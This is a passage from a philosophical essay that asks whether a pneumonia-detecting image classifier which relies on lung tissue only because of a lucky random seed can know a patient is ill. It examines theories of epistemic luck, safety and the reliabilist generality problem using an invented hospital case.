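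He does think there can be good epistemic reasons for inductive assumptions that draw on knowledge of the subject. His example is an early network for reading handwritten digits, which LeCun and colleagues designed in 1989 using what they knew about recognising shapes. A stroke that matters in one part of an image probably matters in another, so they made the network look for the same local patterns everywhere. When that network reads a digit correctly, its success isn't due to a lucky choice of design. But the same knowledge wouldn't help the hospital choose between its two features, because a network built to find small shapes anywhere in an image can find a metal token as easily as a patch of diseased lung.

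Training on images from many hospitals can give the hospital an assumption that separates tissue from marks. If each scanner leaves a different mark, a model that relies on marks has to learn a separate rule for every hospital, while one rule about lung tissue can work for all of them. The tissue function is then the simpler of the two because it holds in more places, which is also a reason to trust it, and the bias towards simplicity favours it. Two hospitals may be too few, since Zech and colleagues' network still did worse at Indiana after training on images from two sources. A shortcut that looks the same everywhere, such as a chest drain, would remain just as simple however many hospitals contributed images.

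## Does luck in receiving a sound model undermine its knowledge?

If nothing in the images or the training decisively favours one feature, the invented hospital got a model that relies on lung tissue because of the seed it used. Sixty of its hundred runs produced a tissue model, and the one it deployed happened to be among them. Suppose that this model outputs "pneumonia" for a patient who has pneumonia, that the output depends on the disease visible in her lungs, and that it expresses a belief. Does the model know that she is ill, even though another seed could have produced a model that relies on the scanner mark?

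In 1968, the philosopher Peter Unger proposed that someone knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that they are right about it. *Getting It Right By Accident* accepts that knowledge requires this, but is tentative about whether it is enough. The hospital got a tissue model by accident, but it doesn't follow that the model is right about this patient by accident.

### Harmless and harmful luck

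Unger himself thought that luck can play a large part in how someone comes to know something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of luck that he considered harmless. The known fact may itself be an accident, as when a witness sees a car crash. The knower may be lucky to exist, like the only survivor of a plane crash, who still knows that she survived. Or she may be lucky to have the ability to know things, which Unger called facultative luck. In the encyclopedia's example, a bullet enters a woman's head but narrowly misses the parts of her brain needed for thought. She is extraordinarily lucky to be able to know anything, but she does know that someone shot her.

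Duncan Pritchard later called this "capacity luck." *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2007) describes an example from his 2005 book in which a branch narrowly misses a woman's eyes shortly before she sees something. Her luck doesn't stop her from knowing what she sees.

In 1992, Mylan Engel distinguished luck in having evidence from luck in being right. If a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank, she has evidential luck, because she could easily have missed seeing his face. But given what she saw, it is no accident that her belief is true. Someone who reads the correct time from the stopped clock has the other kind of luck, because given only the position of the hands, it is a coincidence that the time really is 8:14. Engel called this veritic luck and argued that it is the only kind that destroys knowledge.

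Pritchard kept Engel's term but defined a true belief as veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A nearby possible world is a way things could easily have gone. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that this definition does not count the stopped-clock belief as lucky. A dependable clock rarely stops, so in most nearby worlds it is running and the belief is true. Pritchard's final condition on knowledge is stricter and requires the person to avoid error in nearly all, if not all, of the nearby worlds where she forms the belief in the same way.

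This is the safety condition, and a high probability of being right does not guarantee it. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, imagines two people whose lottery tickets have lost. One infers that she has lost from the billion-to-one odds against her. The other has read the result in a reliable newspaper. A misprint is more likely than a winning ticket, yet only the newspaper reader seems to know she has lost. Pritchard's explanation is that the first belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint would have required several careful people to make mistakes.

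Hamid Vahid argued in 2001 that some evidential luck is harmful too, because a person lacks knowledge if she could easily have been unjustified in holding the same belief. He applies this to a story by Gilbert Harman, in which Jill reads an accurate newspaper report that her president has been assassinated. If she had turned on the television, as she usually does, she would have seen a false official denial and would no longer have known what to believe. Vahid concludes that she doesn't know about the assassination, while Engel thinks she does. The encyclopedia uses the bank teller as a counterexample to Vahid. If the teller had kept her eyes on the cash drawer, she would have had no good reason to believe the robber was the bank's president, but she did look up, and she clearly knows who he is.

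The table gives an example of each kind of luck from the invented hospital.

| Kind of luck | Example | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity luck | A power cut nearly destroys the only copy of the model's weights | Harmless |
| Evidential luck | The patient moves just after the technician has taken a clear image | Harmless |
| Luck in being justified | A doctor reads a correct report just before a clerk attaches a mistaken correction | Disputed |
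| Veritic luck | A mark model reports pneumonia in a sick patient whose image happens to have the mark | Destroys knowledge |

### The case for calling seed luck capacity luck

The seed has its effect before the patient arrives. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so the network always gives the same answer for the same image. A tissue model's answer depends on the lungs. It would ordinarily have been "no pneumonia" if the patient had been healthy, and still "pneumonia" if a different scanner had taken her picture. So if the signs of disease are clear, the answer is true in nearly all the nearby cases in which this network gives it. The hospital was lucky to have such a network, much as the woman in Pritchard's example was lucky to have working eyes.

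This argument depends on the assumption that the finished network, rather than the training process, is the way the belief is formed, and that assumption needs its own defence.

Pritchard's 2013 paper describes a case in which one stroke of luck gives a woman both the ability to know something and the evidence for it. She happens to glance down as a sniper tries to kill her, which saves her life, and the same glance shows her that her socks don't match. She is lucky to be alive and to know about her socks. But she got a good look at them, so it isn't a matter of luck that her belief is true.

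Baumann's *No Luck With Knowledge?* describes a case closer to that of the seed. A woman sets a fine Swiss watch by a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The watch is extremely reliable and will not need setting again for decades. A year later, she looks at it and correctly believes that it is 13:19. Baumann thinks most people would say she knows the time, and he would say so even if she had never used the watch to tell the time before. He suggests that we judge luck by how something originated and knowledge by performance over time. He admits that finding out what most people would say would require asking a representative sample of English speakers, so his case shows only what one philosopher finds plausible.

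The watch works much like the one-layer network with two matching features. Its mechanism moves the hands at the right speed but can't correct the initial setting, so a watch set ten minutes fast stays ten minutes fast. Likewise, training never corrects the difference between the network's two weights, so a seed that happens to set the right difference produces a sound model.

Seed luck does differ from the standard examples of capacity luck, because a different seed might have given the hospital a working network that misses pneumonia in many of its new patients. In the standard examples, different luck would not have led to false beliefs. If the branch had hit the woman, she would have been blind and formed no beliefs by sight. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a student, Emma, who learns an obscure fact about Napoleon because a computer glitch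 put her in an expert's class. Carter points out that without the glitch she would have learned something else, rather than believed something false about Napoleon.

Inherited colour vision suggests that this difference doesn't matter. If a mother carries a gene for red-green colour blindness on one of her two X chromosomes, each of her sons has an even chance of inheriting it. A son who doesn't inherit it could easily have been born with colour vision that led him to misjudge which fruit was ripe. Yet he can still know by looking that a strawberry is red.

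Vahid's condition gives the opposite result for the network. Suppose the patient's image shows both diseased tissue and the scanner mark. A mark model would have given the same answer for a bad reason, so the belief that she has pneumonia could easily have been unjustified. On Vahid's view, the tissue model therefore doesn't know she is ill. But his condition also implies that the bank teller doesn't know who robbed her, which is a strong reason to reject it.

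### When a model uses the right feature

When a model depends on the wrong feature, Vandenburgh locates the luck in the method itself and compares the model's answers to blaming a bus crash on the company that runs 80% of the city's buses. Always blaming that company would usually give the right answer. But nobody could know from the 80% alone that the company was responsible for a particular crash, because the figure has no direct connection with what happened. The scanner mark has the same weakness as evidence about a particular patient.

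His test for this kind of luck is to change the relevant feature and keep the irrelevant one the same. If a model recognises gulls partly by the water behind them, it may label a warbler in front of the same water a gull. The equivalent test at the hospital uses an image of a healthy patient that has the scanner mark. A model that relies on the mark would report pneumonia, while one that relies on the tissue would not.

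To check for nearby errors, Vandenburgh considers similar situations in which the same algorithm gives the same result, so he holds the trained model fixed. On his account, a tissue model's answer can be safe whichever seed produced the model. He asks whether a model's users can know that its outputs are correct, which requires more than safety, but his argument gives no reason to count a model's lucky origin against it.

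A model can even pass this test without ignoring the irrelevant feature completely. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, x and y are each 0 or 1, and a model has to say whether x is 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers yes if z is greater than 0.5. Changing y can change z, but it never changes the answer.

The two-feature network becomes a model of this kind if it answers yes when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than 0.5. Training leaves w1 + w2 = 1. If w1 is greater than 0.5, the answer is correct for all four combinations of tissue (diseased or healthy) and mark (present or absent). If w1 is less than 0.5, the answer is wrong whenever the two features differ. Since w1 = (1 + a − b)/2, where a and b are the starting weights, w1 is greater than 0.5 whenever a is larger than b. If the computer draws both starting weights at random from the same distribution, half of all seeds will produce a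 model that is correct for every combination.

A model that is right in every combination can still be right by a thin margin. With w1 = 0.51, a sick patient without the mark gets a score of 0.51, just enough for a yes. If the signs of disease in her image were 3% fainter, the score would fall to about 0.495 and the answer would be wrong. With w1 = 0.9, the signs would have to be about 44% fainter to change the answer. Both models are right about her and rely mainly on tissue, but the first could easily have been wrong.

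Whether the model has knowledge also depends on where a hospital uses it. Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19. Its positive results may be safe where SARS is rare, but where SARS is common even a correct result is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. Likewise, a tissue model that can't distinguish pneumonia from another lung disease may know that a patient has pneumonia in a city where the other disease is rare, but not in one where it is common, even though its weights are the same.

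### Faculties that are reliable by accident

Philosophers have also invented cases in which a person's belief comes from a reliable source but doesn't seem to be knowledge. Alvin Plantinga imagined a rare brain lesion that gives its victim mostly absurd beliefs, but also the belief that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this belief, but the process that causes it can't go wrong, because it occurs only in people with the lesion. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has a thermometer in his head, which a surgeon implanted without telling him. It constantly gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

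All three philosophers deny that these people's beliefs count as knowledge, and many others agree. If they are right, the tissue model's reliability isn't enough for knowledge. But there are several explanations of what these people lack, with different consequences for the network.

BonJour and Lehrer think that knowledge also requires the believer to have a good reason for trusting the source of the belief. Pritchard's book describes a similar case, the naive chicken-sexer, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but doesn't know how she does it or even that she is reliable. He says that she suffers from reflective luck, meaning that from her own point of view it is a matter of luck that her beliefs are true, even if they are safe. The hospital's network is in much the same position. The developers have its validation score, but an ordinary image classifier doesn't use that score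 and has no other evidence that it is reliable. This would be just as true if all hundred runs had produced tissue models, so on this explanation the seed makes no difference to whether the network has knowledge.

Carter uses Truetemp to argue that safe belief isn't enough for knowledge, which must also come from the believer's own ability. He compares Truetemp to someone whom a demon strikes with lightning every 25 December. That person has no ability to be struck by lightning, and Carter says Truetemp exercises no ability either. Truetemp can't set out to learn the temperature, because the truth just comes to him. Similarly, a classifier can't set out to examine a patient. If knowledge requires that kind of control, the classifier lacks knowledge whichever seed produced it.

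Plantinga's explanation concerns how the source of the belief came about. He holds that knowledge must come from faculties that work as designed, and that the design must be successfully aimed at truth. The lesion is a malfunction that happens to cause one true belief. This is the explanation that might make the seed matter, because the seed is part of how the network came to use lung tissue.

| Source of belief | Did feedback from correct answers shape it? | Does the believer have a reason to trust it? |
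|---|---|---|
| Brain lesion | No | No |
| Truetemp's implant | Perhaps, when the surgeon developed it | No |
| Norman's clairvoyance | The story leaves this open | No |
| Human eyesight | Yes, through evolution and learning | Yes |
| Tissue model | Yes, but mark models got the same feedback | No |

### Setiya's demand

Kieran Setiya writes about moral knowledge, but he makes a general demand that a believer's reliability must itself be no accident. If evolution gave people their moral beliefs by a process unrelated to the moral facts, any that were true would be true only by accident. As Kurth (2013) explains in a review of Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong*, Setiya concludes that it isn't enough to show that a method is reliable, and that there must also be an explanation of why it is. In another review of the book, Machuca (2014) explains that, under Setiya's condition, someone who knows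 a fact knows it by a reliable method and uses that method because it is reliable.

Setiya tries to meet the condition in ethics by arguing that human beings are disposed by nature to believe moral truths. Kurth thinks this leaves too much unexplained, and Machuca notes that Setiya ends by hoping this claim is true. A network's reliability would need a different explanation, and its training is the obvious place to look for one.

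In one sense, the tissue model does use tissue because tissue is reliable. In the two-layer version of the network, training raises tissue's effective weight from 0.0009 to 0.9 and the mark's from 0.0001 to 0.1. The seed gave tissue a slightly larger starting weight, but almost all of its final weight came from feedback, because tissue predicted the right answers in the training images. If tissue had carried no information about the diagnosis, its weight would not have grown in this way. The lesion has no comparable history, because nothing shaped it to produce true beliefs.

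In another sense, tissue's reliability doesn't explain why the model uses it. If the two starting weights had been swapped, the same feedback would have raised the mark's weight to 0.9 and tissue's to 0.1. Feedback explains why the model relies on something that predicted pneumonia at the first hospital, but not why it relies mainly on tissue, which is the only one of the two that predicts pneumonia reliably at the new hospital.

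On this stricter reading, the answer may depend on the patient. If her image shows both diseased tissue and the mark, any of the tied models would predict pneumonia, so feedback is enough to explain why the tissue model diagnoses her correctly. If her image shows diseased tissue alone, only a tissue model would be correct, and the explanation has to include the seed. Setiya's demand is therefore hardest to meet for patients whose correct diagnosis depends on the model using a sound feature.

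### Swampman, evolution and stable abilities

One reply is that a faculty can provide knowledge even if it arose entirely by accident. In a story by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman has excellent eyesight, although neither evolution nor learning shaped it. If he looks at a tree, it seems that he knows it is there. Ernest Sosa used Swampman against Plantinga's theory, because nothing designed Swampman's eyes. If Swampman can know about the tree, an accidental origin doesn't rule out knowledge. The network's origin is also less accidental than Swampman's, because the network learned from correct answers.

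Davidson, however, told the story to argue that Swampman would have no thoughts about trees or anything else, because thoughts get their content from past contact with the world. Anyone who accepts this can't use Swampman as an example of accidental knowledge. Even those who reject it may hesitate to rely heavily on a judgement about such an improbable creature.

A less exotic reply is that everyone's faculties depend partly on luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose experiences are exactly like ours but whose senses a demon has made unreliable. We are lucky not to be in his position. If this luck destroyed knowledge, nobody could know anything about the world, so we can't require that a faculty be free of all luck. Setiya's demand allows for some luck. Evolution explains why human eyes are reliable, because animals that saw badly were less likely to survive and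 reproduce.

Even so, the stricter reading of the demand may exclude too much human knowledge. Natural selection could only favour eyes that worked where our ancestors lived. Suppose two possible visual systems would have worked equally well there, but only one could later distinguish the greys in an X-ray. Selection would not have favoured either, so humans might have got the useful one by chance. Few people would conclude that a radiologist can't know what an X-ray shows. A defender of Setiya could reply that radiologists practise on X-rays and learn from their mistakes, whereas the deployed network has had no feedback that distinguishes tissue from the mark.

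John Greco and Sosa consider what an ability is like now rather than how it arose. Carter, who draws on their work, describes cognitive abilities as competences whose exercise reliably produces true beliefs. Greco adds that an ability must be stable and integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. This requirement explains why the lesion's victim doesn't know he has a lesion, since the belief has no connection with anything else he has learned. Truetemp's implant also seems too isolated at first, but it might become an ability if he lived with it for years and learned to use it alongside his other senses.

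The tissue model's ability is stable because its weights are fixed. Integration is harder to assess. A classifier that only reads X-rays has no other abilities for this one to cooperate with, so the integration requirement seems either trivial or inapplicable. It would be more meaningful for a language model that also reads the patient's notes and can revise a diagnosis that conflicts with them.

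Pritchard now requires ability as well as safety. In his 2013 paper, someone uses a coin toss to guess what colour socks the next person she meets will be wearing, and a helpful demon changes the socks to match her guess. Her beliefs are always true, so they are safe, but they don't respond to the facts. The tissue model doesn't have this defect, because its output depends on the state of the patient's lungs.

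| Theory | What knowledge requires | Does the tissue model know? | Does the lucky seed matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchard | A safe belief that comes from ability | Yes in clear cases, if its skill counts as an ability | No, if the network is the method |
| Vahid | A belief that could not easily have been unjustified | No | Yes |
| BonJour and Lehrer | A reason to trust the source of the belief | No | No |
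| Plantinga | A faculty that works as a truth-seeking design intends | Perhaps, if the developers' aims count as a design | Perhaps, if training is part of the design |
| Setiya | Use of a reliable method because it is reliable | Yes on a loose reading, no on a strict one | Only on the strict reading |
| Greco and Sosa | A stable, integrated ability | Probably | No |

The strict reading of Setiya's demand is the most serious reason to think that seed luck destroys the model's knowledge, because training supported tissue and the mark equally. But the hospital could meet the demand without training another model. It could test its model on sick patients without the mark and healthy patients with it, and be ready to withdraw any model that failed. The seed would still explain how the tissue model arose, but the hospital would be using it because it is reliable.

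## Is the belief-forming method the trained network or the training procedure?

The finished network counted as the belief-forming method in the argument that the tissue model knows its patient is ill. One could also describe the method as training a network with a random seed and using the network that results. Both descriptions fit what the hospital did, but how often the method is right depends on which description is used.

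At the new hospital, the deployed network is right about 94% of patients. The training procedure is right about only 78.4% on average, because 40 of its 100 runs produce a mark model, which is right about 55%. If the procedure is the belief-forming method, the average still applies after the hospital has drawn its model, so even the tissue model's correct answers come from a method that is wrong about more than one patient in five.

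### One belief, many methods

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), is the best-known theory that judges beliefs by their methods. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. But the events that cause a particular belief happen only once, and only something repeatable can be reliable. Conee and Feldman point out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists must therefore assign the events to a type of process, and that they always belong to countless types.

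In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She formed this belief by sight, a fairly reliable type of process. She also recognised a maple from the shape of its leaves, which is a more reliable type. And she identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which people generally do badly. The generality problem is to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

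Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type of method. Someone who chooses the type case by case, already knowing which beliefs she wants to approve, explains no more than a racing expert who says that the winner was a suitable type of horse. The rule also can't assume what reliability is supposed to explain. This excludes describing the tissue model's method as "answering from a sound feature", because a sound feature is by definition reliable.

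The hospital's two descriptions also start the process at different points. Weatherson, in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, compares forming a belief to a journey from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. The traveller's last step completes both the walk from the subway and the whole trip. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but often misses flights, the walk is a reliable process but the whole trip is not. Weatherson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the traveller's arrival was reliable without saying where the process began.

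### Safety under each description

To test whether a belief is safe, we look for nearby cases in which the same method produces a false belief, so we have to decide what counts as the same method. If the method is the deployed network, its weights stay the same while the patient, her position and the scanner vary. A tissue model's diagnosis is then safe if the signs of disease are clear.

If the method is the training procedure, the seed also varies across nearby cases, and in some of them the hospital uses a mark model. It would miss pneumonia in a sick patient without the mark and report it in a healthy patient with the mark. Vandenburgh's safety condition covers only nearby cases where the same belief is formed, here that the patient has pneumonia. This excludes the missed case but not the false alarm, so the diagnosis is still unsafe.

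Making mark models rarer would improve the procedure's reliability more than its safety. If only one seed in 1,000 produced a mark model, the procedure would be 93.96% reliable, almost the same as the tissue network. But a world in which an engineer typed a different seed is at least as close to ours as one in which a few lottery balls fell differently. Pritchard denied that someone can know from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost, however long the odds are. By the same standard, even one bad seed in 1,000 might make the procedure unsafe.

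The method can also be described more broadly than the trained network but more narrowly than the whole training procedure, as fine-tuning a particular pretrained network. Suppose the hundred runs came from ten pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, and eight of the ten models fine-tuned from the deployed model's pretrained network rely on tissue. Under this description, the method's reliability is 0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 55% = 86.2%.

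| What counts as the method | What can vary in nearby cases | Reliability at the new hospital | Is a clear diagnosis safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed network | Patients and images | 94% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the same pretrained network | The fine-tuning seed as well | 86.2% | No |
| The whole training procedure | Both seeds as well | 78.4% | No |

### The case for the network

Only the network processes the patient's image. The hospital could delete the training code, the training images and the record of the seed without changing any diagnosis. The seed affects a diagnosis only through the weights, which a description of the network already includes.

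We judge people's abilities the same way. An optician who tests a woman's eyesight doesn't average over all the eyes she might have developed as an embryo. If she can read the bottom line of the chart, her eyesight is good, even if a small change early in pregnancy would have left her nearly blind.

How a process starts sometimes affects how we should classify its end. Weatherson imagines hearing an astrologer predict that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election, believing it, and deducing that there will be an election in 2013. Deduction is usually reliable, but he classifies this step as deduction from a belief that an unreliable process produced. Someone who thinks the belief-forming method is the training procedure might likewise say that the hospital is using a network that an unreliable procedure produced. But the deduction uses the astrologer's error as its premise, whereas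 the forty mark models passed nothing on to the tissue model.

This side has a harder time explaining why the method shouldn't be described even more narrowly than as the network. The network always gives the same answer for the same image. If the method is these weights applied to this exact image, it will always be right or always be wrong, assuming that identical images come from patients with the same condition. A mark model would then be perfectly reliable whenever it happened to be right.

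Conee and Feldman use a similar case against very narrow types. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, so a process that starts from that look and ends in the belief "elm" is always right, even though Jones has no good reason for his belief.

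### The case for the procedure

Developers choose a training procedure, but no engineer inspects a network's millions of weights and decides they are right for the lungs. If we want to evaluate something people chose for a reason, the procedure is the natural candidate.

The procedure also outlasts any single network. Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier every year with a new seed. The chance that the original model and the next four updates all rely on tissue is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A doctor who thinks of all five as "the pneumonia software" relies on something whose expected accuracy at the new hospital is 78.4% in any given year.

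A test score estimates the accuracy of one particular function, which in the hospital's case is the deployed network. Statistics may still seem to support treating the training procedure as the method, because the standard guarantee for a test score belongs to the procedure of sampling and scoring. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains that this guarantee applies only before the test sample is drawn. At that point the score will probably be close to the model's true accuracy, but the sample actually drawn may be unrepresentative.

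The argument from updates also shows less than it seems to. It gives the hospital a good reason to consider the 78.4% when deciding whether to renew its software contract. But next year's network plays no part in today's diagnosis, and a patient whose image shows clear signs of pneumonia gets the right answer whatever network the next seed produces.

### Goldman's two levels

Goldman's later work offers a way to take both the network and its training into account. Alston's *Goldman on Epistemic Justification* explains that Goldman's 1986 book, *Epistemology and Cognition*, distinguishes more or less native processes, such as seeing, from acquired methods, such as long division. According to lecture notes from UC Davis, what Goldman calls strong justification requires that a method be reliable and that the person acquired it through something that is itself reliable or meta-reliable, meaning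 that it tends to produce reliable methods.

This weakens the comparison with eyesight, because we are born able to see, but the network had to learn to read X-rays, as radiologists do. A closer comparison is a medical school whose graduates all pass the same examination, although 60% have learned to recognise diseased lungs and 40% a scanner's mark. On Goldman's view, even a graduate who reads lungs correctly may lack strong justification because of how she acquired her skill.

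The tissue model meets the first condition, with 94% accuracy. Whether it meets the second depends on how often training must produce a good method. Alston reports that Goldman tentatively required more than half of the beliefs from a native process to be true. If we apply that standard to training, 60 good models in 100 are narrowly enough. But the standard is far too low for medical diagnosis, because it would also count the mark models, with 55% accuracy, as reliable, and so all hundred runs would have produced a reliable method.

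Alston rejects a single standard for all belief-forming methods. He expects more from people's sight in good light than from their memories of early childhood, because we have learned how well each can work. Since a network can reach 94% at the new hospital, 55% is a poor result there, and a training procedure that produces it in 40% of runs is hardly a dependable source of good methods.

The two conditions also give a different result at the first hospital, where every run produces a 95% accurate network. Training is perfectly meta-reliable there, and even a mark model satisfies both conditions. Goldman can deny that the mark model has knowledge in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, his 1986 account of knowledge requires both global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, and local reliability, in situations close to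 the actual one. A mark model is globally reliable at the first hospital, but it isn't locally reliable if a patient could easily have been healthy and still had the mark on her image.

The requirement on how someone acquired a method is most plausible when the method is new. Suppose the medical school's graduate works for ten years and later tests confirm nearly all her diagnoses. It would be strange to say that what her classmates learned still prevents her from knowing what an X-ray shows. A supporter of Goldman could say that the hospital now employs her because of her record, and that hiring people on their records is a reliable way to get good radiologists. The same would apply to a network that the hospital kept using because later tests had confirmed its answers.

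### What the answers to the generality problem imply

The question would remain even if we rejected reliabilism. Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing the relevant type of belief-forming method, and under most of them the relevant type is the trained network rather than the training procedure.

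Common sense does not single out one type of process. The hospital's diagnosis involves reading an X-ray, using a neural network and trusting new software, and these types differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman add that everyday types are too broad. A hasty glance is enough to justify a belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

Alston proposed treating a process as a black box that turns inputs into outputs according to some function. Two networks that gave the same answer for every possible image would use the same method, even if they came from different seeds, while a tissue model and a mark model would use different ones. But if the tissue and the mark always appear together at the first hospital, the two models give the same answer for every image they receive there. Conee and Feldman object that one event can belong to several functions.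 For example, a pot of water boiling at sea level is equally a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling and of a liquid boiling.

Lyons's *Algorithm and Parameters* gives a more detailed rule, on which two beliefs come from the same type of process if the algorithm and all the parameters are the same. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up a product in a table and adding a number repeatedly are different algorithms for multiplication. Parameters are psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina.

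One of Lyons's parameters is the weight the visual system gives each clue when it judges distance. The two weights in the two-feature network work the same way. A network that gives tissue a weight of 0.9 and the mark 0.1 therefore uses a different process from one with the weights reversed, even if both perform the same steps.

Lyons also gives a reason not to make types as narrow as a single image. He argues that recognising dogs and recognising cats use the same algorithm if no injury could remove one ability and leave the other. By this test, a network has one process for many patients, because nobody could disable its response to one patient's image without affecting others. The test might also count two processes in one network, if engineers could cut out the part that responds to the mark and leave the part that responds to tissue.

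However, Lyons explicitly leaves open how far back in time a belief-forming process extends and whether people must acquire their methods reliably. His theory specifies how to describe the network, but it doesn't rule out that the training must also meet some requirement.

*Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) calls Juan Comesaña's answer well-founded reliabilism. As Lyons describes it, the relevant type of method is believing something on the basis of certain evidence. For the tissue model, that would mean believing that a patient has pneumonia on the basis of diseased tissue, so the seed is irrelevant. Lyons objects that this ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief. Grote and colleagues describe Buijsman's proposal that a method need only be reliable in a local range of similar circumstances, provided that the range is large enough to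 rule out an accidental connection between input and output. The tissue model passes this test if the range covers similar patients, and would fail only if a different seed also counted as a similar circumstance.

| Rule for choosing the type | The method in the hospital's case | Does the seed count? |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Several types at once | Unclear |
| Alston's functions | The network's mapping from images to answers | No |
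| Lyons's algorithm and parameters | The network's steps, its weights and the viewing conditions | Left open |
| Comesaña's basis | Diagnosing pneumonia from diseased tissue | No |
| Context | The network for today's patient, the procedure for next year's contract | Sometimes |

The last row is based on the idea that the relevant type changes with the conversation, as the standard for "small" changes when people go from talking about mice to talking about elephants. Conee and Feldman reject this solution too. It fits the hospital case well, because a doctor with a patient and a manager with a contract are asking about different things. But it doesn't tell us whether the diagnosis counts as knowledge when the doctor and the manager are in the same room.

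### Fixed seeds, chosen settings and selected runs

Programmers often fix the seed so that other people can repeat their results, and 42 is a customary choice. With the same code, data and equipment, the procedure "train with seed 42" always returns the same network. If that network relies on tissue, the procedure is 94% reliable at the new hospital, just as the network is.

Fixing the seed at 42 only moves the luck to the custom of choosing 42. Nothing about that number favours models that rely on lung tissue, and a different custom might have given the hospital a model that relies on the mark. If the hospital names the seed as part of its method only after learning that it worked, it repeats the racing expert's mistake. Future updates also remain uncertain, because training with seed 42 on next year's images follows a different path and may produce a model that relies on the mark.

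A hyperparameter can be just as arbitrary as a seed. Suppose that a learning rate of 0.01 produces a tissue model in 90% of runs and a rate of 0.1 does so in 30%. The procedure's reliability at the new hospital is 90.1% with the lower rate and 66.7% with the higher one. If the developer chose the rate by tossing a coin, the procedure's reliability is the average of the two, again 78.4%.

Now suppose the developer chose 0.01 deliberately. If she had evidence that lower rates favour tissue in X-ray classifiers, she would have made the same choice in nearly all nearby cases, and the right figure is 90.1%. If she chose it because training crashed less often, her reason had nothing to do with tissue, and her success with this feature is still partly luck. A setting therefore differs from a seed only when the reason for choosing it relates to which features the model will learn.

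Selecting among runs changes the procedure more. Suppose the developer trains ten models and keeps one that passes a stress test, and the test always tells tissue models from mark models. All ten would be mark models only about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4¹⁰). Almost any set of ten seeds would have led her to a tissue model, so the procedure is practically 94% reliable. The result is then the same whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure, and the diagnosis is safe either way unless even a one in 10,000 chance of getting a mark model counts as a close possibility.

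An imperfect test removes only some of the luck. If it passes 90% of tissue models and 10% of mark models, tissue models make up 0.54/0.58, or about 93%, of those that pass. A procedure that picks a passing model at random is then 91.3% reliable at the new hospital.

A developer who chooses the run with the best score also needs fresh images to measure its accuracy. Grote and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates tend to be too high when they come from the same data used to pick the function. For example, if a hundred models are all 55% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 73% on a stress test of 50 images by chance alone.

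### Do the model, the doctor and the developer use the same method?

If the model has beliefs, it forms them by applying fixed weights to an image. That method is better described as the deployed network than as the training procedure, because nothing in the hospital's history besides the network affects how the answer depends on the patient's lungs.

The doctor's method is to believe what the software reports. Vandenburgh takes the doctor's chance of forming a true belief to be the model's accuracy in the relevant situations, which is again 94%. Lyons allows that a process may span several people, so that a speaker's thinking is part of the process behind a listener's belief. If a process can also span a person and a machine, the doctor's process includes the network's. But the doctor would trust any model with the same validation score, so her method could also be described as trusting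 whatever model the hospital installs. If that description covers all hundred models, her method is 78.4% reliable.

The broader description is more persuasive if the doctor uses the other models too. Suppose a hundred hospitals have each installed a different one of the hundred models, and she works a shift at each. On Monday she forms a correct belief using a tissue model that is 94% accurate. On Tuesday she relies on a mark model in exactly the same way. Her Monday belief now seems much less like knowledge, because she could easily have been at a different hospital that day. If she always works at one hospital, the mark models are only networks it might have installed, and it is less clear that they count against her belief being knowledge.

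The developer has a different belief, that the deployed model relies on lung tissue. She infers this from the validation score, and the same inference would be correct for only 60 of the hundred models, so her method is 60% reliable. The network's 94% accuracy doesn't apply to her belief, because the network's processing of X-rays doesn't produce it.

| Party | Belief | Method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
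| Model | This patient has pneumonia | Applying fixed weights to her image | 94% |
| Doctor | This patient has pneumonia | Believing what the software reports | 94%, or 78.4% if the other models count |
| Developer | The model relies on lung tissue | Inferring it from the validation score | 60% |

The developer also cannot improve her position by collecting the model's answers. Weatherson discusses someone who reads a dependable device, believes what it shows and concludes that the device was accurate on that occasion. Each step looks reliable, but the person is using the device's own reading to check it. Weatherson agrees with Hilary Kornblith that the whole chain is unreliable. He notes that this is awkward for reliabilism, because the final belief then comes from both a reliable step and an unreliable chain. A developer who did this for 1,000 patients would conclude that her model had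 made 1,000 correct diagnoses, and she would conclude the same about a mark model. To learn anything about the model, she has to compare its answers with evidence from another source.

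## Is it a reason for doubt that training could have selected another model?

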